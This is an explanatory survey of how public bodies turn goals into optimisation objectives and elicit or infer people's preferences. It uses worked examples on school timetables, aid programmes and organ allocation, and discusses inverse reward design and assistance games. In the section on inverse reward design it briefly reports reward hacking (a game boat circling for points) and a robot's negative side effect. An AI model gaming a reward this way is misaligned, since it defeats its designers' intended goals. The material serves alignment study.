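# Specifying Objectives and Eliciting Preferences in Public-Sector AI Optimisation

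## What a public system optimises, and how preferences can enter it

Public bodies use computer systems to plan services and allocate scarce resources. A school district sets its start times so that fewer buses can do the same work, a transplant network ranks patients waiting for a donor lung, and a welfare office selects claims to investigate. Some of these systems use modern machine learning, but many are older and simpler, such as regression formulas or integer programs that search over large numbers of yes-or-no choices. In every case, somebody has to turn a public purpose into a quantity that a computer can maximise or minimise. The people affected may want something other than that quantity, and they may disagree with one another about what they want.

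### The parts of a system

Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, set out a small problem, based on San Francisco's schools, that has all the parts of an optimisation system. Ten schools with 5,857 pupils between them must each start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. The decisions are yes-or-no variables, one for each pairing of a school with a time. A *constraint* is a condition that every acceptable solution must meet, whatever it does to the objective, and the only one here is that each school gets exactly one start time. That leaves 3^10, or 59,049, possible timetables. To choose among them the computer needs an *objective function*, the formula it maximises or minimises. In this problem it minimises

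α × (largest number of pupils starting at the same time) + β × (average change from current start times) − (the sum of a score γ for each school's new time).

The Greek letters are *weights*, numbers that set how much each goal counts relative to the others. A transport coordinator would want a large α, while a parent worried about disruption would want a large β and a large γ for a convenient hour at one particular school.

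The largest number of pupils who start school at the same time is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that analysts use in place of the thing that matters, here the cost of buses. When many pupils start at once, the district needs a bigger fleet.

If the formula uses one person's own weights and its sign is reversed, it becomes that person's *utility function*, which gives higher numbers to outcomes the person likes better. The system's objective function is not guaranteed to match it. When a utility function is a weighted sum, only the ratios between weights matter, so the weights in effect act as exchange rates. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. The weighted sum is also a simplification. *Ordering Is Not Deciding* (2026)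 instead uses preference functions, which assign a degree of preference to each level of performance and need not be linear or always increasing. For example, a family may well prefer 8:40 to both 7:50 and 9:30.

In a prediction system, developers choose a target, which is a recorded outcome, and fit a model that estimates how likely that outcome is for each person. Officials then set a threshold, the score above which somebody acts. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes one such tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which helps staff decide whether to investigate a family for child maltreatment. Its target is placement in foster care, or several referrals, within two years. This is a proxy, because there is no record of maltreatment itself to train on. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives two more examples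 of proxies, graduation for academic success and hospital readmission for quality of care.

In such a system, the data determine how much each fact about a person counts towards the prediction. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe in their textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* that the argument about values therefore moves to the choice of target. Some of it also moves to the threshold for acting on the prediction. Suppose a welfare office considers a missed error four times as bad as a needless investigation. If p is the probability of an error, opening a case is worthwhile when 4p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 0.2. An office that considered the two mistakes equally bad would open a case only when p was above 0.5, and better predictions would not show which office had weighed the mistakes correctly.

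### Three timetables

Take an invented district with 20,000 pupils and three candidate timetables. Its analysts estimate the following changes from the present timetable.

| Plan | Yearly saving on buses | Extra sleep per pupil per night | Families who must rearrange work or childcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrifty | $10 million | 5 minutes | 9,000 |
| Late | $4 million | 25 minutes | 12,000 |
| Steady | $6 million | 15 minutes | 2,000 |

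Officials begin with a formula that contains only money and sleep. It adds the saving, in millions of dollars, to the minutes of sleep multiplied by a weight. With a weight of 0.2, an extra nightly minute for every pupil is worth $200,000 a year, or $10 per pupil; with a weight of 0.5, it is worth $25 per pupil. Later they also subtract $500 for each family that has to rearrange its day.

| Formula | Thrifty | Late | Steady |
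|---|---|---|---|
| Saving and sleep, sleep weight 0.2 | **11** | 9 | 9 |
| Saving and sleep, sleep weight 0.5 | 12.5 | **16.5** | 13.5 |
| Saving, sleep and disruption, sleep weight 0.2 | 6.5 | 3 | **8** |
| Saving, sleep and disruption, sleep weight 0.5 | 8 | 10.5 | **12.5** |

Thrifty scores higher than Late if the sleep weight is below 0.3 and lower if it is above. No fact about buses or adolescents determines what that weight should be. When the formula includes disruption, Steady scores highest at both sleep weights.

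A less obvious result in the first two rows is that Steady never comes first on money and sleep alone, whatever the sleep weight. At 0.3, it scores 10.5 while the other two plans tie on 11.5, and changing the weight in either direction puts one of them further ahead. Steady is still a reasonable plan on those two goals, since it saves more than Late and gives more sleep than Thrifty. All three plans lie on the *trade-off curve*, or Pareto frontier, which is the set of solutions that cannot be improved on one goal without getting worse on another. This hardly matters with three plans, because everyone can see Steady. But if a computer searches 59,049 timetables and returns only the highest-scoring one, officials could try every sleep weight and never learn that a plan like Steady existed.

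A constraint can also select Steady. If the school board rules out any plan that disrupts more than 10,000 families, Late is excluded however much sleep it offers, and Steady is the best remaining plan at a sleep weight of 0.5. However, the cap treats a plan that disrupts 9,000 families the same as one that disrupts 2,000.

It matters when preferences enter, as well as what they are. *Ordering Is Not Deciding* contrasts methods that model preferences before the computer searches with methods that produce a set of solutions first and select among them afterwards. Drossman and colleagues note that people often find out which trade-offs they will accept only when they see a concrete proposal, which is one reason to show them solutions early. In a related test, they had language models play parents, principals and transport staff, each with a hidden utility function, in nearly 3,500 conversations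 with an AI system that proposed timetables. Conversation led to the best timetable for the simulated person 65% of the time, compared with 17% after a single exchange. Because the simulated people had fixed preferences from the start, the test measured how well preferences were conveyed and did not address whether real parents have settled preferences to convey.

### Three gaps between the formula and what people want

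The timetable example shows one way an objective can go wrong, the *missing goal*. Disruption mattered to thousands of families, but the first formula had no term for it.

A *faulty proxy* is a different failure. Suppose the analysts estimated sleep from the start times instead of measuring it. They assumed pupils would go to bed at the usual hour, but pupils stay up later and gain only half as much sleep as estimated. With a sleep weight of 0.5 and disruption left out, the true scores are 11.25 for Thrifty, 10.25 for Late and 9.75 for Steady. The officials who picked Late had the right goals and used the weights they intended, but Thrifty was the better plan by their own standard.

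People can also *disagree about weights*. One parent would trade $10 per pupil for the extra minute, another $25. Both have read the table and neither has made a mistake. More data will not resolve this, and any single weight the district adopts will favour one of them. Such differences occur in real planning exercises. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) reports that weights from interviews varied substantially between stakeholders. Economic performance, environmental sustainability and security of supply divided them most, because these goals had high weights overall and those weights differed widely from person to person.

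The gaps can be hard to tell apart from outside. In a well-known case, developers built software to choose patients for a programme of extra care and used health costs as the target. Because Black patients incurred lower costs than equally sick patients of other races, the software understated their needs. Most accounts treat this as a faulty proxy, but *When is automated decision making legitimate?* raises the possibility that the healthcare system really did want to cut costs. In that case the target matched the goal, but the goal left out patients' health. A better measure of sickness would fix a faulty proxy, but it would not change the goal of an organisation that had no interest in sickness.

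### Who sets the objective, and who decides

The oldest method is for officials to write the objective themselves. They debate which criteria should count and how much, and they keep the final decision. This lets them consider several values at once, including ones that are hard to measure, but it can also obscure their reasoning. The same textbook chapter cites work by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on American housing authorities, which placed veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rents and rarely gave an explicit reason. Officials also do not have complete control, because programmers who turn a vague written policy into code make policy themselves when they fill in the details.

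Analysts can also infer an objective from decisions that officials have already made. This is a form of *value learning*, which means estimating an objective from human choices, answers or behaviour instead of writing it by hand. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, estimate how much each household gains from an aid programme and then solve for the weights that would explain how officials ranked the households. They need both steps because a household may come first either because it gains more or because officials favour it. They acknowledge that their method assigns no value to any outcome the analyst leaves out, so it cannot uncover a missing goal, and that the estimated weights may differ from the policymakers' real ones if the ranking depended on something left out. Officials decide what to do with the estimate, and the households have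 no part in it unless somebody asks them.

*Preference elicitation* means asking people structured questions to estimate their utility function or their weights. The usual question is a pairwise comparison, which asks which of two options is better. If someone who considers only money and sleep prefers Late to Thrifty, her sleep weight is above 0.3, provided the weighted sum fits her preferences at all. Suppose she is then asked to choose between saving $8 million with 10 minutes of sleep and saving $4 million with 20 minutes. If she takes the larger saving, her weight is below 0.4, so the two answers place it between 0.3 and 0.4. More goals require more questions, and Zilberstein and colleagues needed about 40 per person for a study of heart transplants. They also argue that the questions should be about the results of a policy, such as deaths on the waiting list, rather than which of two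 patients should get the heart. In their view, people should judge which results are better, and a computer is better at finding a policy that achieves them.

People who answer preference surveys seldom make the final decision. In 2020, for example, 196 people answered questions about priorities for donor lungs in the United States, but a committee was responsible for choosing the priorities (Alcorn, 2020, *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*), and a board has final approval (UNOS, *Building a new, more flexible system for organ allocation*). Respondents can also weigh only the goals a survey lists. If the invented district had asked only about money and sleep, it would have learned nothing about childcare.

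*Participatory design* means involving affected people in decisions about what a system does and how its makers build it. In principle this is the best remedy for a missing goal, since a parent at the first meeting can bring up childcare before anyone writes a formula that omits it. In practice, its effect depends on how much influence the organisers allow. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, distinguish consulting people, including them in deliberation over set options, collaborating with them on new options, and letting them own the process. They examined 80 research papers that described participatory AI projects. Only 8 of the projects let participants give input on the model and its features, its objective or its decision threshold, and none let them conclude that AI was the wrong tool. These were published research projects, so the proportions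 may not hold for government programmes. But *The urban right to AI* (2026) finds the same pattern in a wider literature, where expert institutions define the problem and choose the metrics, and the public can give feedback but has no right to decide.

Participants make the final decision only where they own the process. More often officials make it, as they did in San Francisco. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* describes how policymakers there used an interactive tool to explore many timetables before choosing one. According to Drossman and colleagues, an earlier optimised timetable in Boston had failed because people felt shut out of the process.

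### What the evidence can establish

A theorem shows what follows if preferences have a certain shape, but not whether real preferences have it. Analysts can use past records to recover weights that fit a ranking, but not the reasons behind it. Researchers running an experiment can vary a question and see how the answers change, though the people answering usually have nothing at stake. A randomised field trial has real stakes and supports causal claims, at least for the places it covered. Surveys record the stated priorities of the people who replied. A case history can document who objected and what officials did next, but if it covers a single district, nobody can be sure what would have happened otherwise. Auditors can measure how a live system treats people against a standard, but someone still has to defend the standard. Interviews and workshops are useful for discovering a goal that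 nobody had thought to measure, though they are a poor way to find out how many people share it.

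## Theory: learning an objective from people, and combining what they want

A small error in an objective function does more harm when a computer has many options to search, because the search favours options that the error makes look better than they are. Suppose that every timetable in a district is equally good, and that the analysts' score for each one is off by an independent, normally distributed amount. With three timetables, the analysts will on average overrate the top scorer by about 0.85 standard deviations. With 59,049, as in the San Francisco problem, they will overrate it by more than four, even though each score is just as accurate, because the computer is picking the largest of many more errors.

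Random errors are less serious than a badly specified objective. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot whose designer expects it to cross lawns and dirt paths. She writes a formula that rewards it for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. The formula doesn't cover lava, so when the robot meets some, it drives straight through. This is a "negative side effect", caused by a goal missing from the formula. A faulty proxy leads to "reward hacking", as when a boat in a racing game circled to collect points and never won the race. Both formulas could look sound in the situations their designers had in mind.

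### Treating the formula as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that a machine should treat the written objective as evidence about the intended one. They assume that a designer is likely to write a formula to the extent that it gives good results, by her own true standard, in the setting she has in mind:

P(w̃ | w\*, M) ∝ exp(β × w\*·φ̃)

Here w̃ is the list of weights she wrote, w\* the list she really holds, and M the setting. The symbol φ̃ stands for the results that a machine following w̃ would produce in M, such as dollars saved and minutes of sleep, so w\*·φ̃ is what those results are truly worth to her. The number β measures her skill. At zero she picks a formula at random, and at high values she nearly always picks the best one. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intention:

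P(w\* | w̃, M) ∝ P(w\*) × exp(β × w\*·φ̃) / Z(w\*)

P(w\*) is the probability before anyone sees the formula, and Z(w\*) adds up the exponential term over all the formulas she could have written.

Suppose money and sleep are the only goals for the invented district's three timetables. The officials wrote a sleep weight of 0.5, which selects Late, when they could have written 0.2, which selects Thrifty. If their true weight is 0.5, Late is worth 16.5 to them and Thrifty 12.5, so with β at 0.5 they would correctly write 0.5 in 88% of cases. If their true weight is 0.2, Late is worth 9 and Thrifty 11, and they would write 0.5 by mistake in 27% of cases. The probability that their true weight is 0.5 therefore rises from an assumed 50% to 77%. A written weight of 0.35 would have been equally good evidence, because it also selects Late.

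Next year a fourth plan appears. Dusk saves $6 million and gives 25 minutes of sleep, but 3,000 pupils would walk home after dark. Nobody walked home in the dark under the earlier plans, so officials who did not mind it would have written the same formula as officials who would pay $1,000 per pupil to avoid it. The calculation therefore leaves those two possibilities at their original odds, say even. Compared with Late, Dusk is $2 million better if the dark does not matter and $1 million worse if it does. A computer that takes the formula literally chooses Dusk, and so does one that averages over the possibilities, since the average advantage is $0.5 million. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the machine compare worst cases. Measured against Late, the worst case is a loss of $1 million for Dusk, $3 million for Steady and $4 million for Thrifty, so the machine stays with Late.

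They tested the idea on simulated maps. The training maps had only dirt, grass and a target, while lava covered 5% of the test maps. Machines that treated the formula as evidence avoided the lava far better than machines that took it literally, even when the designer's data had no label for lava. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into a familiar terrain type. The designers were simulated too, so the experiment cannot show that real officials make the mistakes the model assumes.

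The method also needs a lot of prior knowledge. The analyst has to list the objectives the designer might truly hold, and the method cannot recover a goal missing from that list. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) spells out, the analyst also has to know the set of formulas she was choosing from. The method's caution has a drawback too, since a machine that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. In a public agency, this would favour existing arrangements over any reform with a new kind of effect. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) eases the designer's task by letting her write a separate formula for each setting and combining them all as evidence. A district could write one formula for summer and another for winter, which might well include darkness as a factor.

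### Assistance games

In 2016 Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan introduced assistance games, under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same payoff, which depends on a goal only the person knows. The machine starts with probabilities over the possible goals and revises them as the person makes choices, corrects it or answers its questions. Because they share a payoff, both benefit when the person reveals her goal and the machine learns it.

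Suppose a new timetable is worth +6 to the person with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. If the machine adopts the timetable at once, the average payoff is 0.4. If it drops the timetable, the payoff is zero. If it asks her first, the average is 3.6, because she accepts in the good case and refuses in the bad one. Asking remains the best policy as long as she gives the wrong answer less than 47% of the time. Asking would be pointless if the machine were already certain of her goal, so the approach depends on keeping the machine uncertain. It also depends on a correct model of how her behaviour reflects her goal, since a machine that misinterprets her answers will become confident in the wrong goal.

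The same figures could instead describe a city in which 60% of families gain 6 and 40% lose 8. The families then have no single hidden value for a machine to learn. A machine designed to learn one person's preferences would see 60% of answers in favour and infer a person who slightly prefers the plan and often answers by mistake. It would infer the same if the losing families lost 80 each.

Inverse reward design has a similar difficulty. A committee's formula may be a compromise that matches no member's intentions, so there may be no w\* to recover. Even if there is, it represents what the officials meant, and recovering it perfectly would still leave out what parents want, unless somebody had asked them and found a way to combine their answers.

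### Combining the wishes of three people

Three parents judge the original timetables. Ana gives sleep a weight of 0.1 and Ben gives it 0.35, and neither counts disruption. Cara gives sleep 0.5 and subtracts $500 for each family that must rearrange its day.

| | Thrifty | Late | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | **10.5** | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Ben | 11.75 | **12.75** | 11.25 |
| Cara | 8 | 10.5 | **12.5** |
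| Sum | 30.25 | 29.75 | **31.25** |

Each parent's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Two of the three parents prefer Thrifty to Steady, two prefer Steady to Late, and two prefer Late to Thrifty. Whichever plan the board adopts, two parents would prefer the same alternative. If the board withdraws Late before the vote, Thrifty wins. If it withdraws Thrifty, Steady wins, and if it withdraws Steady, Late wins.

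Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet all of the following conditions. The rule must accept any set of individual rankings and always return a complete, consistent ranking for the group. If everybody ranks one option above another, the group must do so too. The group's order of two options must depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person's ranking may always prevail.

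The theorem covers rules that must work for *any* set of rankings, and real disagreements may be simpler. If the parents differed only over the weight on sleep, there would be no cycle. As that weight rises, each pair of plans changes order at most once, so on any pair a majority agrees with the parent whose weight is in the middle. The cycle in the table arises because Cara also cares about disruption. A district that found its families divided over a single trade-off could therefore hold a vote with some confidence.

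Another way out is to use how strongly people feel about the options as well as how they rank them. In 1955 John Harsanyi assumed that each person's choices between gambles satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, that the group's choices do too, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. These assumptions imply that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions. With equal weights, the sum in the table selects Steady.

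Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open, and they can change which option wins. If Ana's scores all double, her preferences stay the same, but Thrifty beats Steady by 40.75 to 38.75. The table avoids this problem only by measuring everyone's satisfaction in millions of dollars of public money, which is a judgement about how to compare people. Peter Diamond raised a different objection in 1967. When two people have equal claims to the last place in a programme, a weighted sum can give the same score to choosing one of them outright and to tossing a coin. Many people think the coin is fairer, and school districts that break ties by lottery seem to share that view.

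### What averaging does to a minority

When everyone's utility function is a weighted sum of the same measures, adding up their utilities and counting everyone equally amounts to averaging their weights. For the three parents, the average is about 0.32 for sleep and $167 for each disrupted family. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) report in *The End Justifies the Mean* that researchers usually default to this average when combining individual decision rules. They are concerned that the same people may lose every time because a public body applies a scoring formula repeatedly.

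Suppose three people must agree on how to rank applicants for public housing. Two want long-standing residents first and give length of residence a weight of +1. The third wants newcomers first and gives it −1. The average weight is +1/3, which produces the same ranking as +1, so the third person disagrees with the order of every pair of applicants. Baharav and colleagues use a standard of proportionality, under which a group that makes up a third of the population should agree with at least a third of the pairwise orderings. They prove that the ordinary average guarantees a minority no share of the orderings.

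Their remedy is the *angular mean*, which treats each person's weights as a direction in space and chooses the direction with the smallest average squared angle to everyone's. If the measures are spread evenly in all directions, two people whose directions are *d* degrees apart order a fraction 1 − *d*/180 of pairs the same way. In the housing example, the angular mean lies 60 degrees from the majority and 120 from the third person, so the majority agrees with two thirds of its orderings and the third person with one third. Under the same assumption about the measures, the angular mean always gives each group at least its proportional share over the long run.

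The example also shows a drawback. The formula can turn 60 degrees away from length of residence only by giving weight to something else. If the only other measure is household size, it gets a weight of 0.87, against 0.5 for residence, though none of the three people cared about household size. The result is proportional, but it is a strange compromise, since the third person is satisfied more often mainly because some newcomers happen to have households of the favoured size.

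How much this matters depends on how far people disagree. The researchers compared the methods on weights from three earlier studies, which covered kidney allocation, food donation and dilemmas for self-driving cars. The ordinary and angular means were within about one degree of each other in all three. Even the least satisfied of the 404 people in the kidney data agreed with about a third of the orderings. The methods diverged only when the researchers kept just the two features that divided people most. In the kidney data, the lowest agreement was then under 0.1% of orderings with the ordinary mean and about 0.8% with the angular mean. The latter still exceeds the proportional share for one person among 404, which is about 0.25%. Because the guaranteed share depends on a group's size, it is useful to a sizeable minority but gives a lone dissenter very little.

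### When people care about the rule itself

So far each person has judged the outcomes, and the designer has chosen how to combine the judgements. But people may also have views about the combination, for instance that nobody should fall too far behind. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, let participants report such views and build them into the objective function. In their main case a planner divides goods among *n* people. The standard objective is the sum of each person's benefit, *u*. Their participatory objective is the sum of

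v = u − α × (average amount by which others are better off) − β × (average amount by which others are worse off).

Each average includes all the other people, with those on the opposite side of the comparison counted as zero. Each person reports their own α, which measures how much they mind being behind, and β, which measures how much they mind being ahead.

Suppose two people need home care and the city has ten hours to give. One gets a benefit of 1 from each hour, the other 0.9. The standard objective gives the first person all ten hours, for a total benefit of 10. If both report an α of 0.3 and a β of 0.1, the participatory objective divides the hours so that each has a benefit of 4.74. The total falls to 9.47, about 5% less. But the result improves from 6 to 9.47 when measured by what the two say they value.

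Shirali and colleagues prove that this pattern is fairly general. The relative loss in total benefit grows at most in proportion to people's dislike of inequality, and it does not grow with the number of people. The gain can be arbitrarily large compared with the loss. But in the worst case, the person who does best under the standard objective keeps only about 1/*n* of her benefit, where *n* is the number of people. In a group of a hundred, she would lose nearly 99% of it. This happens when people want much the same things and the standard objective gives almost everything to one of them, so the problem may be the original allocation. The results also assume that people answer honestly, although someone who expects a small share could gain by overstating how much inequality bothers him. And the planner still chooses which objectives people can express a view on.

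Pairwise comparisons can completely miss a person's dislike of inequality. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model a person with several priorities, a condition they call internal pluralism. Each priority has a weight and ranks whole decision rules. When the person answers a question about a single case, they have to apply every priority to that case without knowing what the rule does in all the others.

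Asha and Bilal have applied for two identical grants. A researcher asks Asha's cousin, who gives equality a weight of 0.9 and family loyalty 0.1, who should get the first grant. Which choice is more equal depends on who gets the second grant. The question doesn't specify that, so equality gives her no reason to prefer either applicant, and she answers "Asha" out of family loyalty. She gives the same answer about the second grant. A system that learns from her answers will give both grants to Asha. By the cousin's own weights, that allocation scores 0.1, while one grant each would score 0.95.

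Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels in this way, the answers cannot reveal it, however many comparisons the researcher collects. In less symmetrical cases, the answers are misleading. Someone who wants Asha to receive 55% of the grants and Bilal 45% may favour Asha slightly in every comparison, and the system will infer that Asha should get every grant. The proof assumes that the respondent treats all the possibilities for the other cases even-handedly. If the researcher mentions that Bilal received the last grant, the priority no longer cancels. Their result gives a formal reason to follow Zilberstein and colleagues' advice to ask about a policy's results.

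A second problem arises when a respondent's priorities conflict and they have to choose anyway. Flanigan and Si reanalysed interviews in which 20 people talked through kidney allocation choices, and found signs of indecision in 18 of them. They then simulated respondents who resolved such conflicts by tossing a coin, following their top priority, or favouring whoever resembled them. The estimated weights were off by 14% to 24% of the maximum possible error. On average, the resulting decisions were nearly as good as the best available, but in the worst case they lost 17% to 39% of the value at stake. Letting the simulated respondents say "I can't decide" usually made learning faster, at least with an algorithm that chose each question based on earlier answers, but real people might overuse that answer to save effort.

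### Options nobody likes and questions nobody asks

Every method described so far starts with a set of options. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, argue that preference elicitation fails people who have been badly served because it starts this way. Their example is San Francisco's school assignment system, which used a matching algorithm without machine learning. From 2011, families ranked as many of the district's 72 elementary schools as they liked, and the algorithm satisfied those rankings as far as places and priority categories allowed. The school board voted in 2018 to replace the system, partly because schools remained segregated.

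A ranking shows which school a family likes best, but not whether the family likes any of them. A family that would rate three schools 9, 8 and 7 out of ten submits the same list as one that would rate them 3, 2 and 1. If both get their first choice, the algorithm treats the two results as equally good. Some families had no car, and there were too few school bus routes to make distant schools practical. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted high-quality programmes in low-resource neighbourhoods, so that children would not have to leave their communities for a good school. Families could not express that by ranking the existing schools. The district gave priority to children from areas with the lowest-performing schools, and most of those eligible got their first choice, but many still enrolled in under-served schools.

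Robertson and Salehi also question whether families have fixed preferences to report. Parents found researching schools slow and frustrating, relied heavily on friends, and then defended their final lists as the best reflection of their child's interests. White, better-off parents said their peers strongly preferred a small group of schools. The schools would have stayed heavily segregated even if every child had received their first choice.

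An obvious reply is that the public can help set the options. Robertson and Salehi largely agree, and suggest that families could weight features such as distance or language programmes, comment on the order of the priority categories, and deliberate about which features to include. Some of this would help. If many families gave a high weight to a language programme that no nearby school offered, the district would learn of demand that rankings don't show. Even a "none of these" answer would let the district distinguish the family with low ratings from the family with high ones.

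But opening the list of options helps only if somebody can supply new ones. Adding Steady to the invented district's list takes an analyst a few hours. A good new programme in a poor neighbourhood needs teachers and a budget, and the office that runs the assignment algorithm may control neither. Deliberation also takes time, which the families with the worst options may not have. And since the winner among Thrifty, Late and Steady depends on which plans reach the vote, whoever decides which proposals are feasible keeps much of the power. In 2014 Matt Kasman, then a doctoral student, used simulations to show that a proposed change to San Francisco's priority order would set back equal access, and the district rejected the change. This was a real debate about the system's rules, but the simulations went to officials rather than families.

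The reply therefore refutes the claim that elicitation must fail whenever the current options are bad. It does not answer Robertson and Salehi's main objection, which is to using elicitation as a substitute for political decisions about what to provide. Robertson and Salehi accept that collecting preferences can build trust where participants have roughly equal power. Their evidence comes from one city with large inequalities, where the limits of a ranked list are likely to be especially severe.

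Officials sometimes deliberately narrow the questions they ask. *Visibly Fair Mechanisms* (Bó, Caspari and Khanna, 2026) studies systems that assign posts in order of merit, where no candidate should lose a preferred post to someone with a lower merit rank. If candidates submit complete rankings of the posts, the only way to follow this rule without leaving desirable posts unfilled is to let them choose in order of merit. In India's civil service, a system close to this left many officers in or near their home regions, which the government thought bad for national integration. Since 2017, officers have ranked the states within each of five zones and, separately, the zones themselves, so they never directly compare states in different zones.

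A simpler scheme, in which officers rank posts only within each zone, shows what this can hide. Suppose the top-ranked officer's favourite post is in the north, but she receives the best southern post on her list and a lower-ranked officer gets the northern one. She has a grievance, but the records contain no evidence of it because nobody asked her to compare the two posts. Bó and colleagues call an allocation *visibly fair* if the preferences on record reveal no violation of merit order. The United States Military Academy's 2006 system also left some preferences unrecorded. Cadets ranked the army's branches and said whether they would serve longer to improve their chances at each one, but the form did not let them say that they would rather have their second choice on normal terms than their first choice with extra years of service.

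An assignment cannot respond to preferences that nobody collected, and the people assigned are worse off as a result, even when the official purpose is a good one. In simulations by Bó and colleagues, merging zones, which meant asking for more comparisons, raised welfare substantially on average, although some individuals did worse. They also prove that under some limits on who may go where, no fixed questionnaire can preserve visible fairness, respect the limits and still make every improvement the limits allow. Because officials have to choose the questions before they see any answers, to be safe they must leave out every comparison that could bring merit order into conflict with the limits, even if it might also have shown that two officers would both be happier swapping posts.

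## Past decisions: inferring the values a programme already acts on

Even if officials never ask anyone about preferences, analysts can use the record of whom they served to infer weights that would justify those decisions. McFadden (1976), in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, did this for freeway routes that the California Division of Highways had chosen. He looked for a rule that the agency acted as if it followed, whether or not any official had it in mind.

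For a programme that hands out a benefit, the rule has a simple form. The programme serves a person when

w × b > c

Here b is the person's expected benefit, and c is a cut-off that depends on the budget. The *welfare weight*, w, is how much each unit of benefit to that person counts. The record shows only whom the programme served, so analysts need an estimate of b before they can infer w.

Suppose an aid programme has 110 places for 200 households, half in the hills and half in the valley.

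| Yearly gain from aid | Hill households | Of these, served | Valley households | Of these, served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | 70 | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| $90 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| $60 | 10 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| All | 100 | **70** | 100 | **40** |

The programme's decisions imply a lower weight on hill households than on valley households, even though it serves 70% of hill households and only 40% of valley households. A valley household that would gain $90 gets aid, while a hill household that would gain the same amount does not. If the valley weight is 1, the cut-off is at least 60 and below 90, so the hill weight is between 0.5 and 1. With equal weights, the programme would have served everyone who stood to gain $120 and drawn lots for the last 30 places among those who stood to gain $90. On average, 82 hill households would then have received aid, 12 more than in the table.

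### Mexico's cash transfers

*What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) applies this reasoning to PROGRESA, an anti-poverty programme that the Mexican government began in 1997. The programme paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, about $20 at the time, on condition that they attended school or saw a doctor regularly. Officials ranked households in poor villages by a poverty score. They first classified each household as poor or not by income, then used a statistical formula to approximate that classification from characteristics such as family structure, occupation, language and housing materials.

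The government had also run an experiment in which 320 of 506 villages, chosen at random, joined the programme in 1998 and the other 186 had to wait until 2000. Björkegren and colleagues used a survey from November 1999 to compare the two groups on consumption, young children's sick days and missed school days. They predicted each household's gain using regressions that let the programme's effect vary with household characteristics. The results were similar when they instead used causal forests, a machine-learning method that searches for groups whose gains differ.

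In the second step, they looked for the weights most likely to have produced the ranking of 7,767 households, allowing for some random error. To tell whether a household ranked highly because it would gain more or because officials favoured it, they needed characteristics that affect how much a household gains but give officials no reason to prefer it. They used fine details of household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. If officials cared about those details, the method could not separate the two explanations.

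On average, the programme raised consumption by about 16%, and indigenous households gained more than others. When the researchers ignored differences in gains, the ranking appeared to give indigenous households 1.8 times the weight of otherwise similar households. When they accounted for those differences, the weight fell to about 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 0.96). As with the hill households, equal weights would have moved indigenous households further up the list.

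Björkegren and colleagues have good evidence that larger gains explain much of the priority for indigenous households, but weaker evidence that the weight on these households was below 1, meaning that the programme undervalued them. The main analysis measures consumption on a logarithmic scale, so it counts proportional gains. When they counted gains in pesos, the weight was above average again, though by much less than the ranking alone would suggest. The same happened when they used only the list of eligible households and ignored the ranking.

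Other weights fit the programme's purpose better. Poorer and larger households counted for more, and a household whose head had finished middle school counted for about half as much as one whose head had not. The weights on outcomes are harder to interpret. About 55% of the implied value of serving a household came from the transfer itself, 45% from higher consumption, and less than 1% from health and schooling, although policy documents had emphasised both. But parents influence health and schooling through how they use the money, and for such outcomes the method measures only how far the programme's valuation differs from theirs. A weight near zero could therefore mean that officials and parents valued health and schooling about equally. The estimates for both were also imprecise.

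### Donor lungs under the old rules

Until 2023, the American system for allocating donor lungs sorted patients into 36 ordered classes by age, blood type and their hospital's distance from the donor's hospital, which was divided into six zones. Medical priority counted only within a class, where patients were ranked by the lung allocation score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines a patient's urgency with the expected benefit of a transplant. A patient with a score of 90 at a hospital 251 nautical miles away therefore ranked below one with a score of 30 at a hospital within 250 nautical miles.

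Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, examined 6,466 ranked lists for lungs from adult donors in 2018, with about 400 patients on each. They looked for a points formula that would come as close as possible to reproducing the lists:

points = 0.040 × allocation score − 0.007 × distance + 1.008 if the blood type is identical, or − 1.008 if it is only compatible

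Children under 12 lost another 1.6 points because the rules gave them lower priority for adult lungs. The formula ranked about 90% of patient pairs in the same order as the official rules.

The ratio of the first two weights implies that 25 points of medical priority are worth about 143 nautical miles. For example, a patient with a medical priority of 50 at 200 miles scores 1.61, while one with a priority of 90 at 251 miles scores 2.85. The formula therefore puts the sicker patient first, whereas the old rules put the nearer one first. They differ because the formula counts every mile equally, but under the old rules distance made no difference within a zone and outweighed everything else between zones. No official ever chose the 143-mile figure, which is an average of those two extremes.

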